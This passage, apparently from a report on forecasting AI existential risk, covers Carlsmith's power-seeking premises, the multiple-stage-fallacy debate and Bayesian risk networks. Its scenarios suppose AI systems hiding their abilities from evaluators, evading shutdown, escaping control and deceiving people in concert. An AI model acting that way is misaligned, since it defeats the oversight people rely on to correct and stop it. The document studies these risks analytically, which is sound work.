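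Ume reasoned that, to pass the test, a system would have to compete with people for resources and avoid their attempts to shut it down. An aligned system could safely show the evaluators what it could do. A misaligned system that capable would have good reason to hide its abilities, or might already be able to cause a catastrophe. It would reveal itself only if it was foolish enough to let the evaluators see what it could do. Ume thought a "yes" was only 6% likely and would most probably come from an aligned system, so it would be very good news. By the law of total probability, a "no" would raise Ume's estimate slightly, to about 64%.

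Ume's argument depends on the evaluators testing a system that can choose whether to reveal its abilities. If they could measure those abilities without its cooperation, or if the system had the skills but was bad at strategy, a "yes" would be much less reassuring. Other participants reasoned differently. Zoe would be a little less worried because the finding would show that evaluators were doing their job well. Xander would add ten points because it would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner. Riley thought the finding could prompt governments to act but would also leave them less time, and was unsure which effect would be larger.

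The same thing happened with a question about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median probability was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the skeptics, and every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. But the two groups were not divided on how such growth would change their estimates of the risk. Ten people would raise their estimates, eight would lower them and four would leave them unchanged. Within the concerned group, five would raise their estimates and six would lower them.

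Vincent and Stella, both in the concerned group, illustrate the split. Their estimates today in the table follow from their other answers.

| | Chance of growth above 15% | Risk today | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent | 35% | 30% | 60% | 13.9% |
| Stella | 52% | 10% | 1% | 19.8% |

Vincent thought that economically useful AI and extremely dangerous AI would have a lot in common, so rapid growth would be a sign of danger. Stella noticed that the question excluded production by AI systems outside human control. Growth that met the definition would therefore show that people had learned to control very powerful systems, and a catastrophe would require those methods to fail later. If the growth happens, the gap between their forecasts will widen from 20 percentage points to 59, and if it doesn't, Stella will be more worried than Vincent.

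Part of this disagreement is about the wording, and a researcher could find out how much by removing the exclusion and asking again. But the forecasts would probably still differ. Flint and three other skeptics saw no connection between growth and risk. Among the skeptics who did see one, Ash would go up from 0.1% to 0.5%, while Dean would go down from 1% to 0.7%.

The concerned group's medians for this question were 26% with rapid growth and 20% without it. A reader who saw only those figures might think the group found growth mildly worrying, which is true of neither Vincent nor Stella. Researchers should therefore publish each person's conditional forecasts and the reasons for them. They should also report how many people would raise their forecasts and how many would lower them, since a question that divides each camp about evenly may reveal a disagreement that has little to do with the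 camps.

### Adversarial collaboration in other fields

Scientists have used adversarial collaboration for decades, usually to design an experiment that will test two conflicting theories. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked people who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. Of the 29 who responded, about 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some in the last group said their project had shown when each side's theory holds.

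These figures probably make the method look more persuasive than it is. All 29 came from projects that had led to a publication or were nearly finished, and nobody from an abandoned project replied. The answers also relied on people's memories of how their views had changed, not on measurements before and after. Nobody said the results had favoured the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their minds enough. As Isch and colleagues acknowledge, this could mean that the experiments seldom produced a clear winner, or that people kept interpreting the evidence in their own favour.

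Most participants said the projects were harder than ordinary research but produced better work, and 27 would do it again, although nine of those had reservations. They recommended choosing open-minded opponents and a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust. One also advised writing down all predictions and conditional beliefs in advance, much as the participants in the AI study did.

Unlike the people arguing about AI, the scientists could collect new data. Bowes and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right, Rigidity-of-Extremes, or Symmetry*, studied whether conservatives, political extremists or neither are especially reluctant to change their beliefs in response to evidence. Supporters of the rival hypotheses jointly ran two preregistered studies with 6,181 participants in all. An earlier version of the paper had the subtitle "The Answer Depends on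 the Question", which suggests that no hypothesis won outright, but the studies gave them new results to discuss. Participants in the 2023 AI study spent eight weeks considering one another's arguments but received very little new evidence. This makes it less surprising that they kept their views, and their failure to converge doesn't show that they would ignore new evidence if it came.

Moderators also had to do a great deal of work for a study of only 22 people, and AI might reduce this burden. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI in a dispute about how strongly members of minority groups stand out to observers, described in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. In a study like the one in 2023, a language model could compare the written reasons of all 121 pairs, though people would still have to check the results.

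Searching for a test that both sides accept can also lead researchers away from the main dispute. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes this problem in a collaboration between supporters of rival theories of consciousness. Every theory had to make a prediction about each experiment, but some could do so only by adding assumptions, and their supporters had little confidence in those predictions. Looking for experiments that suited everyone could also produce tests of side issues. The METR question has some of the same weakness. Both groups could forecast it, and most people agreed that a "yes" would be bad news, but learning the answer would resolve almost none of the median pair's disagreement.

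## Breaking the forecast into a chain of steps

None of the near-term events that Rosenberg and colleagues asked about would settle much of the disagreement. A researcher can also break the catastrophe itself into steps, ask each person how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the answers. If two people give estimates for the same steps, comparing them shows which steps they disagree about.

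### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at Open Philanthropy, sets out the best-known chain of this kind. It has six steps, all with a deadline of 2070, and concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

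| Step | Carlsmith's probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
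| 4. High-impact failures: deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication follows from the definition of conditional probability. For three steps, P(1 and 2 and 3) = P(1) × P(2|1) × P(3|1 and 2), and longer chains work the same way.

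Carlsmith took the first number from his own forecast of AI progress. He gave the second step 80% because many useful tasks seem to need a system that can plan, though he thought collections of specialised programs might do them instead. He found the third step harder to judge. Training that selects strongly against misbehaviour might remove much of the danger, but developers might also misjudge a profitable system, or release a risky one to keep up with rivals. For the fourth step, he expected early failures to make people more cautious, but doubted that the least careful developers would hold back. For the fifth, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far less severe than permanent loss of control.

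Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Billions of people could survive one, so his 5% isn't directly comparable with the forecasts in the 2023 study. His estimate is also a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without one of the steps, for example if scientists built APS systems out of curiosity. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

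He didn't put much weight on the exact figure. With low and high estimates for every step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to over 10%, but he gave only the new total, so readers can't tell which steps he revised.

### What the reviewers and superforecasters answered

Twelve people who reviewed a draft for Open Philanthropy allowed it to publish their numbers. Good Judgment, a company that runs panels of superforecasters, later put the same premises to its forecasters. They answered alone, then discussed the questions as a team and updated. Carlsmith gives their final medians, from May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

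| Forecaster | 1. Timelines | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment difficulty | 4. High-impact failures | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for steps 4 to 6 together | | | Over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
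| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
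| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Over 99% | 50% | – | Over 80% | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | Below 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

These forecasts date from 2023 or earlier. AI has advanced so fast since then that the people who put the probability of the first step at 10% or 25% might well put it much higher today.

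Comparing the steps can reveal a disagreement that doesn't show in the totals. Wallace and the software engineer both arrived at 2%. Wallace thought APS systems were 10% likely by 2070, and that high-impact failures were 95% likely if the first three premises held. The engineer gave these steps 90% and 10%. If both learned that developers could now build APS systems, Wallace's forecast should rise to about 17% (counting his missing sixth answer as 100%) and the engineer's only to 2.5%.

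### Dividing a gap among the steps

Two hypothetical people, Nora and Omar, answer the same three questions. Will developers build a system able to overpower humanity? If so, will it try? If it tries, will people fail to stop it? Nora's overall probability is 24% and Omar's is 1.4%, about a seventeenth of hers.

Because each total is a product, the ratio between the totals is the product of the ratios at each step. Logarithms turn that product into a sum:

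log(24/1.4) = log(0.8/0.7) + log(0.5/0.1) + log(0.6/0.2)

| Step | Nora | Omar | Ratio | Natural log of ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers build it | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 0.13 | 5% |
| It tries to take over | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 1.61 | 57% |
| People fail to stop it | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.10 | 39% |
| All three | 24% | 1.4% | 17.1 | 2.84 | 100% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Nora and Omar should therefore spend most of their time on what goals such a system would have and very little on how soon anyone could build it.

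Percentage points are harder to divide among the questions, because the number of points each answer adds depends on the other answers. Adopting Nora's answer to the second question would multiply Omar's total by five in either of the following cases. If he changed only that answer, his total would rise from 1.4% to 7%, or 5.6 points. If he had already adopted her other two answers, it would rise from 4.8% to 24%, or 19.2 points.

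The method requires both people to use the same steps in the same order, and to judge each step assuming all the earlier ones have happened. Otherwise, they can agree on the probability of each step and still disagree about the outcome. Suppose Nora and Omar both think a company's new system has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and that the company has a 40% chance of releasing it. Nora thinks the company can't tell whether the system is dangerous. Omar thinks it can, and puts the chance of release at 10% if the system is dangerous and 70% if it is safe. The probability that the company releases a dangerous system is then 20% for Nora and 5% for Omar.

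If the researcher asks about danger first, both say 50%, and the whole gap between their forecasts appears at the second question, where Nora gives a dangerous system a 40% chance of being released and Omar gives it 10%. If the researcher asks about release first, both say 40%, and the whole gap appears in the chance that a released system is dangerous, which is 50% for Nora and 12.5% for Omar. Their beliefs are the same in both interviews. They disagree about whether the company can recognise danger, and neither chain has a step for that. Each step's share of the gap is a good guide to where two people should start talking, but the underlying dispute may be about something that affects several steps.

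### Where Carlsmith's readers part from him

The product of the superforecasters' medians is about 0.2%, roughly a twenty-fifth of Carlsmith's 5.1%. The disempowerment step accounts for 65% of that gap, high-impact failures for 30%, and the final step for 27%. The first three steps together account for minus 22%, because the superforecasters thought all three premises were about 42% likely to hold, twice his figure. If all three did hold, his forecast would rise to about 25% and theirs to only 0.5%, leaving the two sides further apart in percentage points than they are now.

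In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5% but considers that number much too low. He didn't use all six of Carlsmith's steps, but his three numbers roughly match a shorter version in Carlsmith's appendix, which has steps for timelines, alignment difficulty and catastrophe. Carlsmith gives these steps 65%, 35% and 20%, and Soares gives them 85%, 95% and 95%. The last step accounts for 55% of the gap between them, alignment difficulty for 35%, and timelines for 10%.

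Soares and the superforecasters both disagree with Carlsmith mostly about what happens once misaligned systems are in use. Soares expected governments and companies to respond incompetently, even to clear warnings. Aschenbrenner, whose overall estimate was a tenth of Carlsmith's, thought people could correct failures fairly easily unless AI suddenly became much more capable or many systems kept up a coordinated deception. Nobody can observe this part of the chain until powerful systems have already failed.

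An analyst can extend the calculation to a whole group by dividing the variance in the logarithms of people's totals among the steps. Each step's share is the covariance of its logarithm with the logarithm of the total, divided by the variance of the logarithm of the total. Among the eight reviewers other than Thorstad who answered all six questions, alignment difficulty and disempowerment each account for about 25% of the variance, timelines for 20%, high-impact failures for 17%, the final step for 11% and incentives for 2%. These shares are rough because they come from only eight people, but no single step dominates. Thorstad's numbers are so low that including them would dominate the calculation, and 84% of his gap with Carlsmith comes from alignment difficulty and disempowerment.

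The final step differs from the others because people could agree on everything AI systems will do and still disagree about whether a world run by them would be bad. Carlsmith thinks this is largely a philosophical question and was reluctant to defer to the superforecasters on it. He moved only slightly toward their forecasts on the other steps, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and their record on such distant questions is less proven.

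### The dispute over long chains

Three of the skeptics in the 2023 study said their main disagreement with the concerned group was that extinction would take a long series of specific events, which they considered unlikely. A story with six steps that each seem 80% likely has only a 26% chance of coming true, although the conjunction fallacy can make it seem much more likely. Carlsmith shares some of this unease. His own account strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and he has a general sense that such visions of the future turn out wrong. He also argues that forecasting the conclusion directly, or using very few premises, can hide how many things have to happen.

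Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, thinks the method itself is at fault. His main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2%. By the following March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

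Trump's win does not by itself show that 2% was too low, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* concedes this and bases its argument on the contrast between 25% and the market price. Anyone who had watched Trump get through four stages should have concluded that he was a stronger candidate than they had thought, and raised their estimate of his chances in the remaining stages. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver did not imagine himself in that position. He says this is hard to do because people change their minds much less when they suppose a surprising event than when they see it.

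Multiplying probabilities that were judged separately can give a result that is far too low. In an invented example, a forecaster thinks AI systems are equally likely to be hard or easy to control. Each of six steps toward catastrophe has a 90% chance if they are hard to control and a 10% chance if they are easy. Judged separately, every step has a 50% chance, and the product is 1.6%. But the first step, if it happened, would be strong evidence that control is hard. Given the earlier steps, the second therefore has an 82% chance, the third 89%, and the others about 90%. The correct product is about 27%, some 17 times higher.

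Conditioning on earlier steps can also lower a step's probability. A trillion-dollar disaster might frighten governments into acting, which would make disempowerment less likely than it seemed beforehand. Carlsmith allowed for this when he gave that step only 40%. Failing to condition therefore doesn't always make the final estimate too low, but it does when one hidden cause makes all the steps more likely.

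Yudkowsky also complains that people avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so adding steps lowers the product even if the new steps are almost certain. Someone who never goes above 90% can't give a ten-step chain more than about 35%, or a twenty-step chain more than about 12%. His other complaint is that people leave out alternative routes to the same outcome. Trump, for example, won enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage to avoid the convention fight in the sixth, so he never had to pass a stage that was supposed to be necessary.

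Yudkowsky criticized most harshly an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people for later revival, would work. Kaufman had multiplied about 30 probabilities, and he replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay sided with Kaufman. They objected that calling the method a fallacy lets a critic dismiss any multi-step estimate without finding a mistake in it. One recalled that the best forecasters in a large tournament had used such chains all the time.

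The commenters are right about the name, since the multiplication rule is a theorem. An estimate is wrong only if the forecaster has misjudged a step or treats the result as the probability of the outcome by every route. Carlsmith tried to rule out such errors in his own estimate with a three-step version, which also gave about 5%. But this is weak evidence, because he didn't reach the two figures independently. He says he was already used to thinking in six steps and had tried to make the versions consistent.

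Some direct evidence comes from Kokotajlo and the superforecasters, who estimated both the individual steps and the overall risk. In both cases, multiplying the steps gave the lower figure. Kokotajlo, who worried about this problem in his review, gave step probabilities that multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians for the steps multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate of 1%. Their case is less clear, because a group's medians needn't be consistent with one another.

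### Whether catastrophe or survival needs many steps

Teshi, a concerned participant in the 2023 study, called the skeptics' style of reasoning "default-success", meaning that they expected humanity to survive unless a series of things went wrong. Yael, also in the concerned group, summarised it as "Extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that extinction would require many steps. The concerned group tended to think survival requires many steps, because people have to find a way to align powerful systems, every important developer has to use it, and it has to keep working as the systems improve.

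Soares made much the same complaint about Carlsmith's report. Lifland thought Carlsmith and his readers underestimated the risk because they asked how to avoid a catastrophe instead of how to reach a state where the danger has passed.

Moderate-sounding probabilities can support either a low or a high estimate of the risk, depending on whether the chain leads to catastrophe or to survival. Suppose someone lists five things that must go wrong for a catastrophe and gives each a 50% chance, given the ones before it. The product is 3%. The same person then lists five things that must go right for survival and gives each an 80% chance, for a product of 33%. The second chain seems to put the risk at 67%, but the risk would be only 3% if the first chain captured all of it.

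The numbers don't have to contradict each other if each chain describes only one route. Together the routes cover 36% of the possible futures, and the person has said nothing about the other 64%, in which people survive despite some failures or die in a way that isn't on the list. Someone who bases a low estimate on the first chain assumes that nearly all of those futures are safe, while someone who bases a high estimate on the second assumes that nearly all of them are deadly. The camps may disagree mostly about that 64%. Wesley came close to saying so in the recorded call with Blake, by asking why humans would end up fine in 99% of the futures that nobody had predicted.

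A researcher can look for this by first asking everyone for a direct estimate, then for both chains, and then for the chance of catastrophe in the futures that neither chain covers. Calculating the risk from several routes at once requires a network instead of a single chain.

### Whether decomposition makes estimates more accurate

Most of the experiments test estimates of quantities, not the probabilities of events. In a typical problem, someone might estimate how much fuel a country's cars burn in a year by multiplying the number of cars by the distance each travels and the fuel used per kilometre. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) expected this kind of decomposition to help only if the answer was extreme and people were very unsure of it. They reanalysed two published studies and found that decomposition had improved accuracy on nine problems of that kind but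 not on six others. They then ran their own experiments, in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems, and again found that decomposition helped with extreme and uncertain values.

The method may help less with an AI catastrophe than with a fuel estimate, even though the catastrophe's probability is very uncertain and skeptics consider it extremely small. People usually know something about the parts of a fuel estimate, and a mistake about the number of cars needn't affect a guess about distance. But someone who is too optimistic about AI in general may be too optimistic at every step. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, warns that multiplying is especially sensitive to correlated errors. Errors partly cancel when some answers are too high and others too low, but if each of six answers is four-fifths of what it should be, the product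 is about a quarter of the right value.

There is much less evidence about forecasts of events, as *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* concludes after a search for studies. Researchers could test breaking forecasts into steps on questions that resolve within a year or two. They could randomly assign forecasters to answer directly, in three steps or in ten, and score everyone once the answers were known. The results would show whether longer chains generally make forecasts too low, but not by how much for an event as distant and unusual as human extinction.

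## Building a causal network

A chain of steps describes only one route to catastrophe. Someone who thinks AI could destroy humanity in several ways needs a Bayesian network, which can include all the routes and any causes they share. The conditional trees were simplified networks, usually with a single path. To build a network from a list of cruxes, a researcher chooses the events, draws arrows from causes to effects, fills in the probability tables, and checks whether the network matches the person's beliefs.

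### Choosing the events and drawing the arrows

Some cruxes need to be split into separate events before they go into a causal network. The 2023 study asked whether evaluators would find that AI systems can copy themselves and evade shutdown. This question combines the ability with its discovery. The ability could cause a catastrophe, but the discovery is only a sign of the ability, so the network should have one arrow from the ability to the discovery and another from the ability to the catastrophe.

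Other cruxes overlap with the outcome. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, rules out any crux of the form "the outcome happens and so does something else". Such a crux would look very informative without explaining anything.

To draw the arrows, the researcher asks which events directly affect the probability of each of the others. Leaving out an arrow is also a claim. If neither of two events leads to the other, even indirectly, the missing arrow means that they are unrelated once their causes are known. The researcher can check this by asking, "If you already knew whether developers were racing, would learning that an AI system had escaped change your estimate of the probability of misuse?" If the answer is yes, the diagram is missing an arrow or a shared cause.

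The arrows in a causal network can't form a loop, which makes feedback hard to represent. For example, an AI accident might lead to regulation, which would affect the chance of another accident. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving events dates. Accidents in 2028 can then affect regulation in 2029, which can affect accidents in 2030, but each extra date adds more probability tables to fill in.

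### Filling in the tables

The table for an event needs one probability for every combination of its direct causes. Two yes-or-no causes have four combinations, and ten have 1,024. At five minutes per answer, ten causes would take a forecaster about 85 hours, slightly more than the median skeptic spent on the whole 2023 study.

A noisy-OR model needs only eleven answers for the same ten causes. For each cause, the forecaster estimates the chance that it would produce the event if it were the only cause present. The eleventh answer, called the leak, is the chance that the event happens when none of the ten causes is present. The model assumes that each cause acts independently, so the event fails to happen only if every cause that is present fails to produce it:

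P(event) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

The product includes only the causes that are present. If an escaped AI system has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, an AI-designed weapon has a 40% chance, and the leak is zero, the chance of a catastrophe when both are present is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70%.

The noisy-OR formula gives the wrong answer when causes work together. An escaped system might be far more dangerous if someone had already built a weapon it could steal. A researcher can ask about that combination separately and use the formula for the rest.

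### Two routes with a shared cause

The noisy-OR model assumes that causes act independently when they are present, but people often mistakenly think it also requires the causes to occur independently of each other. In this invented example, Lena thinks there are two routes to catastrophe. In the misalignment route, an AI system with goals of its own escapes human control. In the misuse route, people use AI to build a weapon that could kill most of humanity. Both are more likely if developers race to release powerful systems without adequate safeguards, and she thinks a race is 30% likely.

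| | If there is a race | If there is no race |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system escapes | 80% | 10% |
| People build the weapon | 75% | 5% |

Arrows run from the race to the escape and the weapon, and from each of those to the catastrophe. As above, Lena gives the escape a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe and the weapon a 40% chance, with no leak.

If there is a race, the misalignment route has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe (0.80 × 50%) and the misuse route has a 30% chance (0.75 × 40%). Together they give a 58% chance (1 − 0.6 × 0.7). Without a race, the chances are 5% and 2%, or 6.9% together. Lena's overall estimate is therefore 0.3 × 58% + 0.7 × 6.9% = 22.2%.

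An analyst who ignored the race would get a different answer. Averaged over both possibilities, the misalignment route has a 15.5% chance and the misuse route has a 10.4% chance. If they were independent, the total would be 1 − 0.845 × 0.896 = 24.3%, which is too high by about two percentage points. In 1,000 futures, misalignment would be enough to cause a catastrophe in 155 and misuse in 104. Independence implies that these overlap in only 16 futures, but the race brings both dangers together in 37, and a future with both still contains only one catastrophe. (When a catastrophe requires several steps to happen together, as in a chain, ignoring a shared cause makes the total too low instead.)

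The mistake matters more when Lena learns something new. She starts out thinking the weapon is 26% likely. If she learns that an AI system has escaped, she will think a race is much more likely, and her estimate for the weapon will rise to 59%. In the independent model, it would stay at 26%.

Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume their quantities are independent, and that this is rarely justified. Checking every relationship takes a lot of work, since five quantities form 10 pairs and ten quantities form 45. Adding a shared cause such as the race can account for many of these relationships at once.

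### What a causal arrow adds

If researchers invented a technical fix that made escape impossible, Lena's estimate would fall to 10.4%, the chance of a catastrophe from misuse. If she instead learned that no AI system had escaped, it would fall to 4.4%, because that would also be evidence that there had been no race. The first figure is her answer to the causal reading of the question, and the second is her answer to the evidential reading.

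To calculate the effect of the fix, an analyst removes the arrow from the race to the escape, sets the chance of escape to zero, and leaves the other tables unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the general theory of such calculations.

The method requires the arrows to represent causes. Lena's probabilities also fit a diagram in which the arrow between the race and the escape is reversed, perhaps because an escape would frighten governments into rushing out their own AI systems. Both diagrams give the same conditional forecasts, but in the reversed one, preventing an escape would also make a race less likely, and Lena's estimate would fall to 4.4%. A government can't work out what preventing an escape would achieve from arrows that show only statistical connections, so the researcher also has to ask which event causes the other.

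Experts who give conditional forecasts may still disagree about policy. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, experts estimated the chance that a self-spreading program would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that the AI capability in question was widely available. But they disagreed about which release and safeguard policies would best reduce the risk.

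### Testing the network

The simplest test is to compare the network's total with the person's direct estimate. In one of Molly's examples, someone whose direct estimate is 10% works through one crux and arrives at 13%. Neither figure is automatically better, because the person may have overlooked something at first, or the diagram may leave out something they know. The researcher should ask the person about the difference before anyone changes a number.

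A harder test uses probabilities the person never entered. The researcher could ask Lena how likely the weapon would be if an AI system had escaped, and only then show her the network's figure of 59%. If she says 30%, she should reconsider her tables or the diagram.

The researcher should also vary each input to see how much it changes the total. Raising Lena's estimate of the chance of a race from 10% to 50% would raise her total from 12.0% to 32.5%. Doubling the chance of the weapon without a race, from 5% to 10%, would add only 1.3 points, so Lena should spend her time refining her estimate of the chance of a race.

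These tests can show that a network represents someone's beliefs well, but not that the beliefs are correct. Jackson and colleagues point out that modellers usually check a risk model against past outcomes, and that the catastrophes AI risk models describe have not happened.

### Existing models of AI risk

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) was an early attempt to represent two opponents' views in one model. It applied ASI-PATH, a model introduced in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), to a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. ASI-PATH contains fault trees, diagrams that start with a disaster and work backwards through the combinations of events that could produce it. Bostrom and Goertzel disagreed about whether people could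 evaluate an AI's values, whether people could build an AI with desirable values, and whether an AI could develop such values by itself. Baum and colleagues found that these differences could have a large effect on the estimated risk. They worked from a well-documented dispute, so the numbers are their own interpretation of the two positions.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) covers far more of the debate. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), builds on an earlier diagram of cruxes by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. It begins with analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, then maps several debates:

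- which technologies could lead to high-level machine intelligence
- whether progress would be gradual or sudden, and whether AI systems would improve themselves
- whether training could produce a system that pursues goals of its own (a "mesa-optimizer")
- whether safety research could prevent this
- how people might lose control, including through an AI takeover

The project's software can combine probabilities for all these questions, but its published work is mainly a map of how the questions relate. An arrow in the map means that one question bears on another, not necessarily that one event causes another, so assigning probabilities to the questions would not be enough to predict the effects of a policy.

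When the team described its plans in *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, experts who disagreed had not yet filled in the map. The team wanted to find out first whether experts meant the same things by the same words. In pile sorting, an expert groups cards bearing AI safety terms, adds any missing terms, and explains the grouping. Comparing the results could show whether two experts give different estimates or understand the problem differently. The team had tested this only on its own members and had not worked out how to summarise the results.

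Language models can now help build causal networks. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) describes AMTAIR, a system that turns a written argument into a Bayesian network. A language model first picks out the claims and how they depend on one another, then adds probabilities. Meyer extracted a network from Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and says the system reduces weeks of work to minutes.

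Carlsmith's report is an easy case because it already has numbered steps and probabilities. With most texts, the software has to turn phrases such as "highly likely" into numbers. Meyer argues in the thesis's *Discussion* chapter that people who use such phrases are already reasoning with probabilities, and that exact values often don't matter. The software could still choose a number that the writer would reject, even if Meyer is right. The thesis also includes the *Bucknall Case Study*, in which two people extracted a network by hand from a 2022 paper on near-term AI, but Meyer calls the validation of the system preliminary. Experts who disagree with each other have not filled in these networks. A good next step would be to extract a network from each side's writing and ask the writers to correct it.

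### SaferAI's models of misuse

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks built by the research group SaferAI. Experts filled in one of them. The models estimate yearly economic damage, not the risk of human extinction. Each one multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. The chance of success depends on a chain of steps, such as getting into a network and running malicious code. The estimates depend on which tasks an AI system can complete in two tests of hacking ability, so the forecast changes as AI improves.

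The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine used the IDEA protocol to work on a model of ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized businesses. Even this one model required 50 sets of answers from each expert, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. The experts disagreed much more about quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about the unlimited quantities grew as the hypothetical AI system became more capable.

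When calculating the total, Murray and colleagues drew all the numbers in each run from a single expert. If they had mixed one expert's estimate of the number of attackers with another's estimate of the damage per attack, some runs would have represented nobody's view.

For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the estimates by playing five different cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. Both Claude and human experts supplied estimates for the ransomware model, where Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the experts' estimate of how much AI would increase the total risk was sometimes more than ten times Claude's. The five simulated specialists also disagreed less than the nine human experts, so their answers are a poor measure of how much people disagree.

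The nine experts had not been chosen for opposing views on AI, and they all had to use SaferAI's structure. In a discussion below *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's online summary, a commenter objected that this could hide the main disagreement. If experts agree on the narrow questions but still disagree about the total risk, they must disagree about the model. The commenter also pointed out that the models leave out how profitable attacks attract more attackers and how heavy losses make defenders invest more. A SaferAI researcher agreed that these were limitations, but replied that when experts are asked broad questions, each may imagine a different scenario. The team hopes to ask both narrow and broad questions in future.

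To locate disagreements, the researcher needs to ask each expert for both the model's inputs and a direct estimate of the outcome. Suppose an expert's inputs imply $2 billion of damage a year, but the expert's direct estimate is $10 billion. The expert may have made a mistake or may be relying on something the model omits. If several experts have large differences of this kind, the researcher should change the model's structure before comparing the experts' numbers.

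SaferAI could rely on a standard list of the steps in a cyberattack. Jackson and colleagues note that no equivalent exists for loss of control over AI, a large part of what the concerned and skeptical groups disagree about. The SaferAI researcher said in the same discussion that the team was taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control.

### Swapping tables between two people

If two people fill in the same network, a researcher can replace one person's tables with the other's and see how the total changes. Marc accepts Lena's diagram and most of her numbers, but he thinks a race is only 10% likely, and that an AI system has a 20% chance of escaping if there is a race and a 2% chance if there isn't. His total is 6.4%, compared with her 22.2%. The table shows the total for each combination of their answers.

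| | Marc's escape table | Lena's escape table |
|---|---|---|
| Marc's chance of a race (10%) | 6.4% | 12.0% |
| Lena's chance of a race (30%) | 13.2% | 22.2% |

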